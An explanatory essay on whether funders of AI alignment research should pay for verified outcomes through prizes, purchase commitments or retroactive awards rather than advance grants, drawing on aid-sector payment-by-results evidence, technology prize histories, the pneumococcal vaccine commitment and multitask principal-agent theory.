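# Should funders of AI alignment research pay for measurable outcomes?

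## What it means to pay for outcomes, and how alignment research is paid for now

A funder makes an advance grant, also called push funding, before the work starts, based on a judgement about the person or the plan. A funder makes an outcome payment only if the researcher delivers a result. When the funder announces an outcome payment beforehand and opens it to anyone who delivers, it is also called pull funding. The great majority of money for AI alignment research comes as advance grants. Some writers and donors would like part of it to depend on results, an old idea that is getting new attention because of the very large AI fortunes of 2026.

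The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes alignment research as a search for ways to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. It adds that methods that work on present models may fail on more capable ones. The research ranges from experiments on trained models to pure mathematics. Many of its funders hope to prevent a catastrophe, and it is hard to make payment depend on something not happening.

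### The results chain

Aid agencies have experimented with outcome payments since about 2000, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them. Their basic tool is the results chain, the sequence of steps from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes and final impact. Outputs are what the work directly produces, and outcomes are the changes the funder wanted. *Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra, 2023), a review of 48 sources for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, illustrates the chain with antenatal visits near the bottom and maternal mortality at the top. The table shows the other steps, with an alignment project for comparison.

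| Step | Maternal health | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Midwives' pay, a clinic, medicines | Salaries, computing time |
| Activity | Midwives examine pregnant women | Researchers run experiments |
| Output | Antenatal visits | A paper that describes a new method |
| Outcome | Safer births | AI developers adopt the method |
| Impact | Lower maternal mortality | A lower chance of catastrophe |

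A funder can tie payment to any row. The donor might cover the midwives' salaries, pay the clinic a fee per visit, pay a bonus for each birth without serious complications, or reward the health ministry when maternal deaths fall. In principle, an alignment funder could likewise pay a salary, pay a fee for a paper, or give a reward when developers use the method. Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe, so a funder could tie payment to the last row only by using somebody's estimate.

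What a funder pays for changes what the recipient has reason to do. A clinic controls the number of visits fairly well, but if it is paid by the visit, it has little reason to look for a better way of keeping mothers alive. Payment for fewer deaths would give it that reason. However, deaths depend on many things besides the clinic, so they are a weak sign of how well it has worked. Dijkstra points out that a donor may therefore refuse to pay people who tried hard but were unlucky, or pay people who did little but were lucky. Fear of these errors often leads donors to pay for outputs or even processes instead, and so to give up much of the innovation they had hoped to encourage. An alignment funder would face the same difficulty, because a company's decision to adopt a method must depend on its product plans and costs as well as on the quality of the research.

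### Principal, agent and measure

In economics, the principal is the party that pays and the agent is the party that does the work. According to Dijkstra, their relationship is difficult because they may want different things and the principal cannot see how hard the agent is trying. Outcome payments address both problems. If the agent earns money only by producing what the principal wants, the agent has a reason to want it too, and the principal doesn't need to watch the agent work. Clist and Verschoor (2014), in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, attribute much of the promised benefit to this link between the agent's pay and an outcome the principal cares about.

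Whether paying for outcomes works depends on the measure, meaning the indicator, score or verdict that determines the payment. Clist's *Payment by Results in Aid* gives two simple examples: the number of wells a charity installs and a government's vaccination rate. Clist and Verschoor warn that correlation with the desired outcome is not enough to make a measure good. An agent with several tasks can concentrate on the one that pays and neglect the others. Raising the measure without achieving what it stands for is called gaming.

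Dijkstra points out that where principal and agent already share an objective, paying for outcomes solves no problem and may only add risks and costs. Many people work on alignment because they fear the same catastrophe as their funders. But a researcher may also want publications, a secure job and a problem that is fun to think about, and a newcomer attracted by a large prize may mainly want the prize. How much the aims of funders and researchers overlap at the start seems to be an open empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a small nonprofit and a commercial contractor.

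### The forms an outcome payment can take

A prize is the simplest way to pay for outcomes. The sponsor announces a target, a sum and rules, and pays the first or best entrant to meet the target under those rules. Judges working for the sponsor decide whether an entry qualifies. Entrants carry the risk of failure, because they spend their own or their backers' money and most win nothing. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first privately built three-person craft to reach space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed, and one won the prize in 2004.

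In an advance market commitment, buyers make a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that meets a specification, before the product exists or before anyone supplies it at scale. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines in low-income countries. The manufacturer bears the risk that development fails or that the product does not meet the specification. The buyers must write the specification in enough detail for both sides to rely on it years later, when an expert body checks the product against it.

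Retroactive funding rewards finished work according to how valuable the funder, or a jury it chooses, thinks the work turned out to be. The funder doesn't have to set a target beforehand, so it can reward a discovery that no prize committee would have thought to ask for. The researcher, or an investor who covered the costs in the hope of a share of the reward, bears the risk that the work may fail or that the funder may not recognize its value.

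In the aid sector, payment by results means paying out money after someone has verified agreed results. The UK's former Department for International Development (DFID) was one of the pioneers. Its *Designing Delivering PbR Programmes* sorts these contracts by how much of the money depends on delivery, which step in the results chain triggers payment, and whom the donor contracts with. Results-based aid pays partner governments. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has paid countries a sum for each additional child vaccinated. Results-based financing pays service providers, such as clinics or companies. In both, the recipient bears the risk on the share of the money that depends on results. In the model that DFID's *Payment by Results* describes, recipients choose how to reach the target, and robust verification triggers payment. Independent verification is usually more credible, though not every scheme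 has had it.

In a social impact bond, third-party investors pay for a social programme up front, and an outcome payer, usually a public body, repays them if the programme reaches agreed outcomes. The service provider gets its money early, and the investors take the loss if the programme fails. If the outcome payer is an aid donor, the contract is called a development impact bond. According to Dijkstra, an investor usually finances an intermediary, which pays the service providers. A validating agency then confirms the results, and the donor reimburses the investor.

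All five forms move at least some of the risk of failure away from the funder, who bears nearly all of it under an advance grant. *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR)*, a summary that builds on Clist and Verschoor's paper, accepts this transfer of risk only as a means of strengthening incentives. A donor with many projects can absorb one failure, but a recipient may depend on a single project, and the more a recipient fears loss, the less effort a given promise of payment will motivate. The difference is extreme when a foundation with hundreds of grants funds a doctoral student with one thesis. The funder can reduce the recipient's risk by paying part of the money in advance and the rest on delivery, which makes the scheme a mixed design.

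### Who pays for alignment research in late 2026

Most funders budget for "AI safety", which also covers policy, security and the training of new researchers. Their totals therefore overstate how much goes to alignment research.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, dominates the funding of alignment research. It draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is no longer its only source of money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200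 million from other donors in 2025, across all the causes it supports.

Few people direct this money. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, wrote that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators for over $140 million of grants that year, or nearly $47 million each. The team has since grown, with one new technical grantmaker in January 2026, according to the Coefficient Giving staff profile *Matt MacDermott*. In May, Coefficient Giving opened a hiring round for ten or more grantmakers and senior generalists across its teams for AI and other catastrophic risks. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists 70 full-time staff on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, most of them outside the technical team.

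These people also solicit proposals and help shape them. Mendel reports spending most of the working week trying to attract better proposals, by writing calls for proposals and pitching research agendas to promising scientists. One researcher asked for $10,000 of computing time and, after several conversations, received a $1 million grant for an ambitious software verification project, which led to a company called Theorem.

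The bulletin also estimates funding in the rest of the field. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because one fund gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | 8 |
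| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | 1 |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving exceeds the funder's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two counts use different definitions of AI safety. The rows add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.75 billion in 2026, with a generous allowance for error. Several smaller funds make quick grants to individuals and new projects, and a newcomer, Lightcone Commons, expects to give about $20 million in its first year.

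Public funding is modest by comparison. The main source for alignment research is the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Governments, companies and charities have since brought it to £27 million. The institute says the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. These criteria all concern the plan or the team rather than results already achieved. Staff shortlisted 101 applications and helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

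The winners range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One group at Stanford is testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, hoping that developers could then predict and steer what kind of model it produces. According to the UK AI Security Institute's programme page, *The Alignment Project*, each grant is worth £50,000 to £1 million. The institute says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

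AI companies fund alignment research by employing their own researchers and by giving some money to outsiders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, which is about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the fund. OpenAI has no influence over which projects win. It describes its internal alignment spending as heavy but gives no figure. In-house work may well receive the most funding of all, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The separate OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, has also begun to give money. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that more than $130 million of grants are in preparation under a programme with four areas: the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

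### The expected wealth, and why it has revived the idea

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went public on November 18, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that this pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion a few days after the offering. Its employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will more than match.

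No one knows how much of this money will reach alignment research, or when. The share prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. As Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the prospectus mentions only "philanthropic causes" and leaves the recipients and timing open. Founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that global health and animal welfare charities were preparing for the same money, and that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Even a small share of the money would matter, because one per cent of the founders' pledge, at the offering price, would roughly equal what Coefficient Giving now spends on AI safety in a year.

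More money does not bring more people to judge proposals. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A team lead at Coefficient Giving writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within several years. Without one more grantmaker, the team lead writes, millions of dollars will usually go unspent for another year. Each new recruit would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

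Before making an advance grant, someone has to find the researcher and assess both the researcher and the plan, so the labour grows with the number of grants. With a prize or purchase commitment, the funder defines a result once, sets a sum for it, and examines only the work of those who claim to have reached it, whether or not anyone had heard of them before. If checking a claim takes little work, a small staff could responsibly promise a very large amount. Proposals in 2026 have included a prize of $100 million or more for a hard technical target, and purchase commitments for safety tools.

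The shortage of grantmakers is real, but it supports this conclusion less than it seems to. One reader of the team lead's post, who had sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered to name five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The reply was that some organisations want a wider mix of donors, some could spend more but not in ways that would meet Coefficient Giving's bar, and others are waiting in a queue. Much of the new staff time would also go into finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

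Coefficient Giving has also found ways to spend faster without paying for results. It has cut approval steps, so that a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the investigator's, and it makes larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, exceeds the technical team's entire grantmaking in 2025, which was about $150 million according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Large grants to proven teams let a funder spend more with little extra work, but they don't help capable people whom no grantmaker has met.

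Supporters of outcome payments argue that funders should promise a substantial share of future funding for verified results, so that anyone who can produce them can earn it without first persuading a grantmaker. Opponents say that nobody can yet specify or measure the results that matter most in alignment, and that funders do better to back capable people and promising plans in advance. The two sides disagree about what donors got for their money when they tied aid to results, what social impact bonds achieved, whether anyone can measure progress in alignment well enough to pay for it, and whether such payments would push out exploratory research, whose useful results, if any, nobody can specify at the start.

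## The case for paying for outcomes

Most of the arguments for pull funding in AI safety come from economists who studied innovation or foreign aid. Oscar Delaney summarizes them in *AI safety prizes* (2026). A funder who pays for finished research pays only for "work that was actually valuable", and a prize makes sense when the target is clear but nobody knows how to reach it or who is best placed to try. Other essays from 2026 go further and propose committing billions of dollars to pull funding.

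### Who does the work, and how

A grant applicant usually knows more than the funder about the project's chances, but can't easily prove it. An able researcher with no track record and a weak one with a good pitch may submit very similar proposals. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to tell them apart. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* makes the same case to the US government, arguing that officials can set a goal without deciding who should pursue it or which technical approach is best. Delaney adds that if the funder can already tell who will win, it should fund that person in advance instead.

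An older argument about funding methods comes from foreign aid. Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff (2010) complained in *Cash on Delivery* that aid donors track inputs because they are quick to count, and so end up "buying things instead of buying development". They wanted a donor and a government to sign a contract, for perhaps five years, with one simple measure of progress that a third party would check. For primary schooling, the donor would pay $20 for each final-year pupil who sits an approved exam, up to the base year's enrolment, and $200 for each pupil beyond that. A country with a base of 100,000 that brought 110,000 pupils to the exam would receive $4 million, half of it for the last 10,000.

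The government would have "complete discretion" over its strategy. It might build schools, improve transport, connect schools to the electricity grid or experiment with vouchers, and it could spend the reward as it liked. The economist William Easterly, endorsing Birdsall and Savedoff's book on the proposal, welcomed this freedom as much as the emphasis on outcomes. Later trials of results-based aid tested whether governments gained this freedom in practice.

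Alignment researchers might value the same freedom. A researcher with a grant to develop one technique has a reason to persist after it stops looking promising, if only because the funder approved that plan, while one working toward a prize can switch immediately. But Birdsall and colleagues wanted their scheme to add to existing aid, so the government would already have schools and teachers when it signed. A researcher without a salary starts from a much worse position.

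A prize is also open to people whom no grantmaker has met. In 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles. It drew 195 applicants, including three high schools and 35 universities, according to Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*. Rethink Priorities, in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, cites a study of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, in which people from outside a problem's field were more likely to solve it. Some advocates hope that very large prizes would also attract company founders, whose investors would pay for the work in return for equity. These advocates concede that such founders would pursue exactly what the funder had specified, and might leave after collecting the money.

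### The funder's time and money

Very large prizes, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific technical results, save grantmakers less time than advocates hope, because prizes need staff too. Rethink Priorities quotes an expert on prizes who thought that a $50,000 award might cost $500,000 or more to run properly, including publicity and persuading people to enter. In 2004 DARPA cut 104 applicants to 15 finalists by reading technical papers, watching demonstration videos and visiting workshops. A commenter on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* thinks that people who like prizes underrate this work, which includes chasing potential entrants and giving them fast feedback, and overrate how much a large prize attracts entrants. Most of these costs probably rise much more slowly than the prize money, so a $100 million prize should still save grantmakers time, but a $50,000 one may not.

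If nobody meets the terms of a prize, the funder keeps the money. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, describes a $30 million prize that American electric utilities offered in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won the technical competition the next year, but most of the payment depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, so the sponsors did not pay for a product that few customers wanted. Whirlpool still had to cover its development costs. An electric utility can ignore such losses more easily than an alignment funder can, because the entrants who lose an alignment prize might otherwise have spent the year on other safety research.

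Paying later also means judging later, when people know more about which work mattered. Delaney expects that advanced AI may by then help evaluate entries, which would save scarce expert time now. One reader of the post proposed a scheme based entirely on hindsight. For each of ten years, juries would decide who had done most to make things go well in that year, and they would decide again every year for the following decade. Each of the 100 verdicts would come with a $10 million prize, for a total of $1 billion. The reader admitted that "the whole game" lies in choosing jurors and getting them to describe what they would count. That seems only partly right to me.

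Even with a well-chosen jury, a researcher in 2027 would have to guess what people will admire in 2037, so the reward would give little guidance about what to work on.

Delaney also thinks prizes would suit donors who made their money at AI companies. Some researchers hesitate to take such money because of how it would look. Clear criteria and independent judges would reduce that worry, though not remove it.

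### The timing argument

Delaney suggests that if investment returns are very high, paying a prize later instead of a grant now "could easily be a >2x multiplier". Suppose a funder's money doubles in a year. A grant of £1 million today then costs the funder as much as a prize of £2 million next year. A researcher who is sure of winning, and who values £1.10 next year the same as £1 today, values the prize at £2 million ÷ 1.1, or about £1.82 million. The prize therefore gives about 1.82 times as much incentive as the grant for the same money.

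One reader replied that this works only if the funder expects a higher return than the researcher does. If the researcher's own money would also double, the £2 million prize is worth only £1 million to them today, and there is no gain. In general, the multiplier is (1 + *f*) ÷ (1 + *r*), where *f* is the funder's rate of return and *r* is the researcher's discount rate.

Few researchers can be sure of winning a prize, and all of them have to pay for the work first. Suppose each entrant has a one-in-ten chance and needs £100,000 now, including salary, from an investor who is repaid only if the entrant wins. To break even on average, the investor must ask for £1 million from a winner, ten times what would be enough if success were certain.

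| | Entrant and investor want 10% | Entrant and investor want to double their money |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of a certain £2m prize | £1.82m | £1m |
| Value today of a one-in-ten chance of it | £182,000 | £100,000 |
| What the investor must ask for after a win | £1.1m | £2m |
| What a prize of that size costs the funder today | £550,000 | £1m |

Ten grants of £100,000 would also cost £1 million today. In the first column, the funder could attract the same ten researchers for £550,000, but in the second it would save nothing, and the winner would keep nothing beyond the pay in the budget. These sums assume that nobody minds risk. A researcher who does will want more than £200,000 in expected winnings to give up a sure £200,000, so the funder has to offer a larger prize.

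The first column may describe a university scientist fairly well. The second would be closer for venture investors, who would have to finance many of the entrants for a very large prize and who compare each opportunity with AI companies. The assumption that the funder's money will double is also questionable for shares that anyone can buy, because if most investors expected the shares to double, they would already have bid up the price. The shares might also halve, leaving the funder without enough money to pay a promised £2 million. Delaney notes that the purse needs a vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy. A funder that holds safe assets to reassure entrants gives up most of the return that made waiting attractive.

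Prizes may also suit many of the new donors, who can't sell their shares before spring 2027 but could announce one sooner.

### Where the advocates stop

Delaney ranks AI safety research areas by how well a funder could specify and check a result, and does not recommend prizes for every area.

| Research area | Delaney's view | Reason or possible prize |
|---|---|---|
| Compute verification: checking what the chips in a data centre are doing | Most promising | A funder can describe the needed technology in detail |
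| AI control: containing a model that may be misaligned | In between | A benchmark contest with a minimum detection rate and a computing budget |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Partly suitable | Some problems have answers that are easy to check, but the field changes quickly |
| Alignment science | Pessimistic about a detailed technical prize | Expert panels could judge instead |
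| AI policy | Probably a poor fit | Quality is too subjective |

For compute verification, Delaney's main example is a device that would let an existing data centre run AI models but not train new ones. The funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices, or pay for one working prototype that met targets for cost and quality. In AI control, entrants might use a weak model to build a supervisor for a stronger one that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The supervisor would have to flag malicious actions reliably enough to qualify.

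Some interpretability puzzles have definite answers, such as finding the hidden trigger in a model that somebody has tampered with. But a funder that names an approach may find a year later that the field has lost interest in it. Delaney cites sparse autoencoders as an example, a once-popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features.

Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution in alignment science itself in enough detail, even for a narrow part of the problem. A diverse panel of researchers could award a prize of perhaps billions of dollars if they agreed with great confidence that someone had solved alignment. Delaney doesn't favour relying on this, because progress will probably come in many increments. Annual awards for the best papers would recognise those increments, but judging them would take up the experts' time that prizes were supposed to save.

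Other advocates are more hopeful. One proposal is to spend a few million dollars on having experts define outcomes and set a price for each. Its example price for automating circuit tracing, a way of following the computations inside a model, is $1.2 billion. A reader objected that many alignment problems lack robust measures. In reply, the proposal's author suggested formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, and trusted judges where the rules have to be looser. Relying on judges gives up much of the promised objectivity.

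### What the technology prizes achieved

Delaney concedes in a footnote that a prize will not necessarily cause the winning work to happen. Advocates often pass over this when they cite precedents. Their favourite is the Ansari X Prize, for which they say teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million. Rethink Priorities lists that tenfold figure alongside another estimate that entrants spent 40 times the purse. It did not vet either number, and warns that researchers may be more likely to study successful prizes. Its best guess is that entrants for the average large prize spend two to ten times the purse. All these figures include any money that competitors would have spent without a prize.

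The winner's story shows how large the difference can be. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for SpaceShipOne and described the project in a memoir. According to The Space Review's *Paul Allen's past (and future) in space*, Allen met the designer, Burt Rutan, in 1996, and they signed a development agreement in 2000 for a craft apparently meant to carry one person. Rutan's company enlarged it to carry three people, as the rules required, only after the Ansari family paid for an insurance policy in 2002 to fund the prize. The expected cost rose from $9 million to $19 million.

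The project eventually cost Allen $28 million. On this account, the prize explains about $10 million of the winner's spending, roughly the size of the purse, plus an unknown part of the later overrun. The prize may also have influenced the project earlier, because Rutan attended the contest's launch in 1996 and was the first to register. Some of the other 25 teams may have existed only because of the prize, but nobody seems to have established how much of their spending was new. By 2006, Allen had recovered more than he spent, through half the prize money, licence fees and a tax deduction for donating the craft to a museum.

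There is better evidence for the DARPA races. None of the 15 finalists won in 2004. DARPA doubled the purse to $2 million, and a Stanford team won the next year. Rethink Priorities describes a doctoral study by Sigurdson that compared scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not, using a sample of more than 1,600. Over the following decade, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This supports Delaney's claim that the races brought diverse talent into the field, although it doesn't show that they produced better vehicles. The races also did not replace advance funding. Kay notes that they made up only a small share of DARPA's research in the area and that teams could draw on government-funded resources.

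Some contests end without a winner. The Google Lunar X Prize, for landing a privately funded rover on the moon, expired unclaimed after its teams had invested more than $420 million, by one advocate's count. The judges of XPRIZE's Feed the Next Billion, a contest for alternatives to meat and fish, awarded no grand prize because they thought no team had met the standard. Advocates reply that even failed contests build communities and attract investment. But one advocate also describes an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers added rules midway and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the objective criteria but failed a subjective judgement, so nobody won the grand prize. Teams that remember this will want a better chance of winning, or a larger prize, before they enter another contest with similar rules.

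Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to establish whether prizes with targets set in advance cause more innovation. It covered nearly 2,000 awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, and in one version of the analysis an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents. Rethink Priorities trusted the direction of the effect but doubted that it could learn much about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery.

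There is stronger evidence for prizes that honour past work without naming a target. A study of 405 scientific prizes found that winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more new entrants in the following five to ten years than similar topics that did not win. This is mildly encouraging for the annual alignment awards that Delaney considered. But a rise in publications shows that scientists moved towards a topic, and is little evidence of whether they would have done more useful work elsewhere.

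Specialists broadly agree that the evidence on prizes is thin. Williams calls the evidence base "very small", because evaluators must estimate how a technology would have developed if no one had offered the prize. *Inventing Prizes*, a survey of awards in the early industrial period, says that enthusiasm for them rests partly on "unexamined case studies". Even Challenge Works (2026), which designs and runs prizes, says the evidence on whether results would have occurred anyway is still emerging. In a review commissioned by Coefficient Giving, Rethink Priorities concluded that funders should consider prizes in specific circumstances, but it was not convinced that very large cash rewards help.

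### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is much larger than these prizes, and several teams have evaluated it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe its design in *Advance Market Commitments*. Vaccine makers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Donors added a subsidy to the first doses, and each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the projected need of 200 million, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The designers tied the money to capacity because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still eventually collect the whole fund.

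By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. These numbers, which advocates cite as a success for pull funding, measure the effect of the vaccine, and the commitment did not cause anyone to invent it. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and two others suited to poor countries were in late-stage development before donors chose which disease to target. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) found that the commitment had "very little influence" on research and development. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, arrived in 2019, about four years later than forecast, and it had also received advance grants. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up new vaccines, although the commitment did encourage manufacturers to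 develop multi-dose vials, which cut costs.

The commitment probably did more for supply and uptake. In the first six years, 53 eligible countries introduced the vaccine, compared with 19 each for the rotavirus and Hib vaccines over equivalent periods. Kremer and colleagues calculate that coverage in these countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues helped design the commitment, but they acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual". Rotavirus is an imperfect comparison, partly because safety concerns about an earlier vaccine led to age restrictions on its successors.

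By March 2015, Gavi had spent $1.184 billion of ordinary funds on the vaccine, more than the $851 million from the commitment. Earlier campaigns and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization had also built demand. Boston Consulting Group therefore declined to credit the results to the commitment alone, and Gavi's evaluators thought demand might have been high even without it.

The medical charity MSF (Doctors Without Borders) argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, yet shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF thinks better information about costs would have allowed a lower price. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but reply that donors could not know this beforehand and that a refusal would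 have led to many deaths. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. This argument is persuasive for a vaccine of known value but harder to apply to an alignment method, because a funder who doesn't know how much the method would help can't tell how much harm a refusal would do.

A purchase commitment might work well for AI safety products that engineers already know roughly how to build, such as an auditing tool or a verification device. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer and colleagues model a firm that must invest before it negotiates with a buyer. Once the firm has spent the money, the buyer can push the price down, and a firm that foresees this invests too little. A binding purchase commitment solves this problem. The problem could be acute for companies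 that make safety tools, because only a handful of AI developers would buy tools for the most advanced models.

The theory also favours paying for outcomes when the target is distant, although the pneumococcal scheme did not properly test this. Kremer and colleagues think the benefits could be larger for distant targets. They intended purchase commitments to supplement direct research support rather than replace it. Some companies' early-stage vaccines ran into technical and regulatory trouble, and from their experience Boston Consulting Group similarly concluded that complex products at that stage probably need several kinds of incentive at once.

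## The case for paying for people and projects instead

The main theoretical objection to outcome payments is that people who are paid for the measurable part of a job may neglect the rest. This matters little when a company is paid to deliver vaccine doses to specification, because the doses are almost everything the donors want. Few jobs are so easy to specify. A good alignment researcher produces results, but also helps colleagues, reports failed experiments and notices when a popular method has stopped working. If outcome payments cause researchers to neglect this other work, a funder could get more by choosing good people and sound projects, paying them in advance and offering no reward for results.

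### When a funder can measure only part of the work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In earlier models, the worker had a single task, and the main drawback of a bonus was the risk it placed on the worker.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and the employer has imperfect measures of some tasks and none of others. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The bonus affects which tasks the worker concentrates on as well as how hard the worker tries. Their main example is the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop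 encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

In the model, the critics are right when teaching basic skills leaves a teacher with less energy for anything else. The best bonus is then smaller, and it can fall to zero. It is larger when one task makes the other easier. Both cases could occur in alignment. A researcher who builds a reliable set of test models to earn a milestone payment may find open-ended experiments easier afterwards. But one who spends the year tuning a detector to reach a target score will have less time for them.

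In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, that the builder will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. A builder on a fixed fee therefore doesn't mind how those hours are divided and follows the owner's wishes. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

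A real builder with professional pride would not abandon all care for a tiny bonus, so the result is best read as a limiting case. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that clauses about finishing on time are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction. They suggest that commercial buyers can safely offer bonuses for finishing on time because they can specify and monitor quality. A device that checks what the chips in a data centre are doing resembles a commercial building, since a specification can cover most of what the buyer wants. Research into why models deceive people is more like home renovation, because its quality is harder to specify.

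They make a similar point about teamwork. If people work partly alone and partly in a team, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, rewards for individual projects will draw effort away from teamwork. A research field has the same problem. One drawback of prizes that Delaney lists is that they give entrants a reason to keep early results, failed approaches and useful tools to themselves, so rival teams repeat each other's work. Delaney's remedy is to add smaller prizes for partial results or promising failures, on condition that the winners share their findings, which pays for some of the sharing that the main prize discourages.

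### How closely a measure follows the goal

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that a contract usually falls short of the best result if it pays for something other than the principal's real objective, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Past correlation between the two is a poor guide, because people change what they do once they are paid according to the measure.

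Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*, illustrates this with a donor that wants an educated workforce and pays a government for each pupil who completes school. Better teaching raises both learning and completion, but it is expensive. Discouraging pupils from dropping out raises completion more cheaply but improves learning less, and may even harm it if disruptive pupils stay in class. A government paid for completion will therefore put too much effort into preventing drop-out, and the completion rate will become a worse guide to learning than it was before the donor's offer.

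Sometimes the easiest way to raise a measure is useless. Clist retells the story of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that paid its secretaries by the keystroke. The company stopped when it found that they were spending their lunch breaks tapping a single key.

A small example shows how much a poor measure can cost. Suppose a researcher puts effort *a* into measurable work and effort *b* into unmeasurable work. The work is worth 3*a* + 4*b* to the funder, and the effort costs the researcher (*a*² + *b*²)/2, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The gain is largest when *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. The value is then 25 and the cost is 12.5, which leaves 12.5 for the two of them to share.

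If the researcher cares only about money and the funder can pay only for *a*, the best bonus is 3 per unit. The researcher then chooses *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, which creates a value of 9 at a cost of 4.5, a gain of only 4.5. A larger bonus would lead to extra effort on *a* that costs more than it is worth, and no bonus on *a* would produce any *b*.

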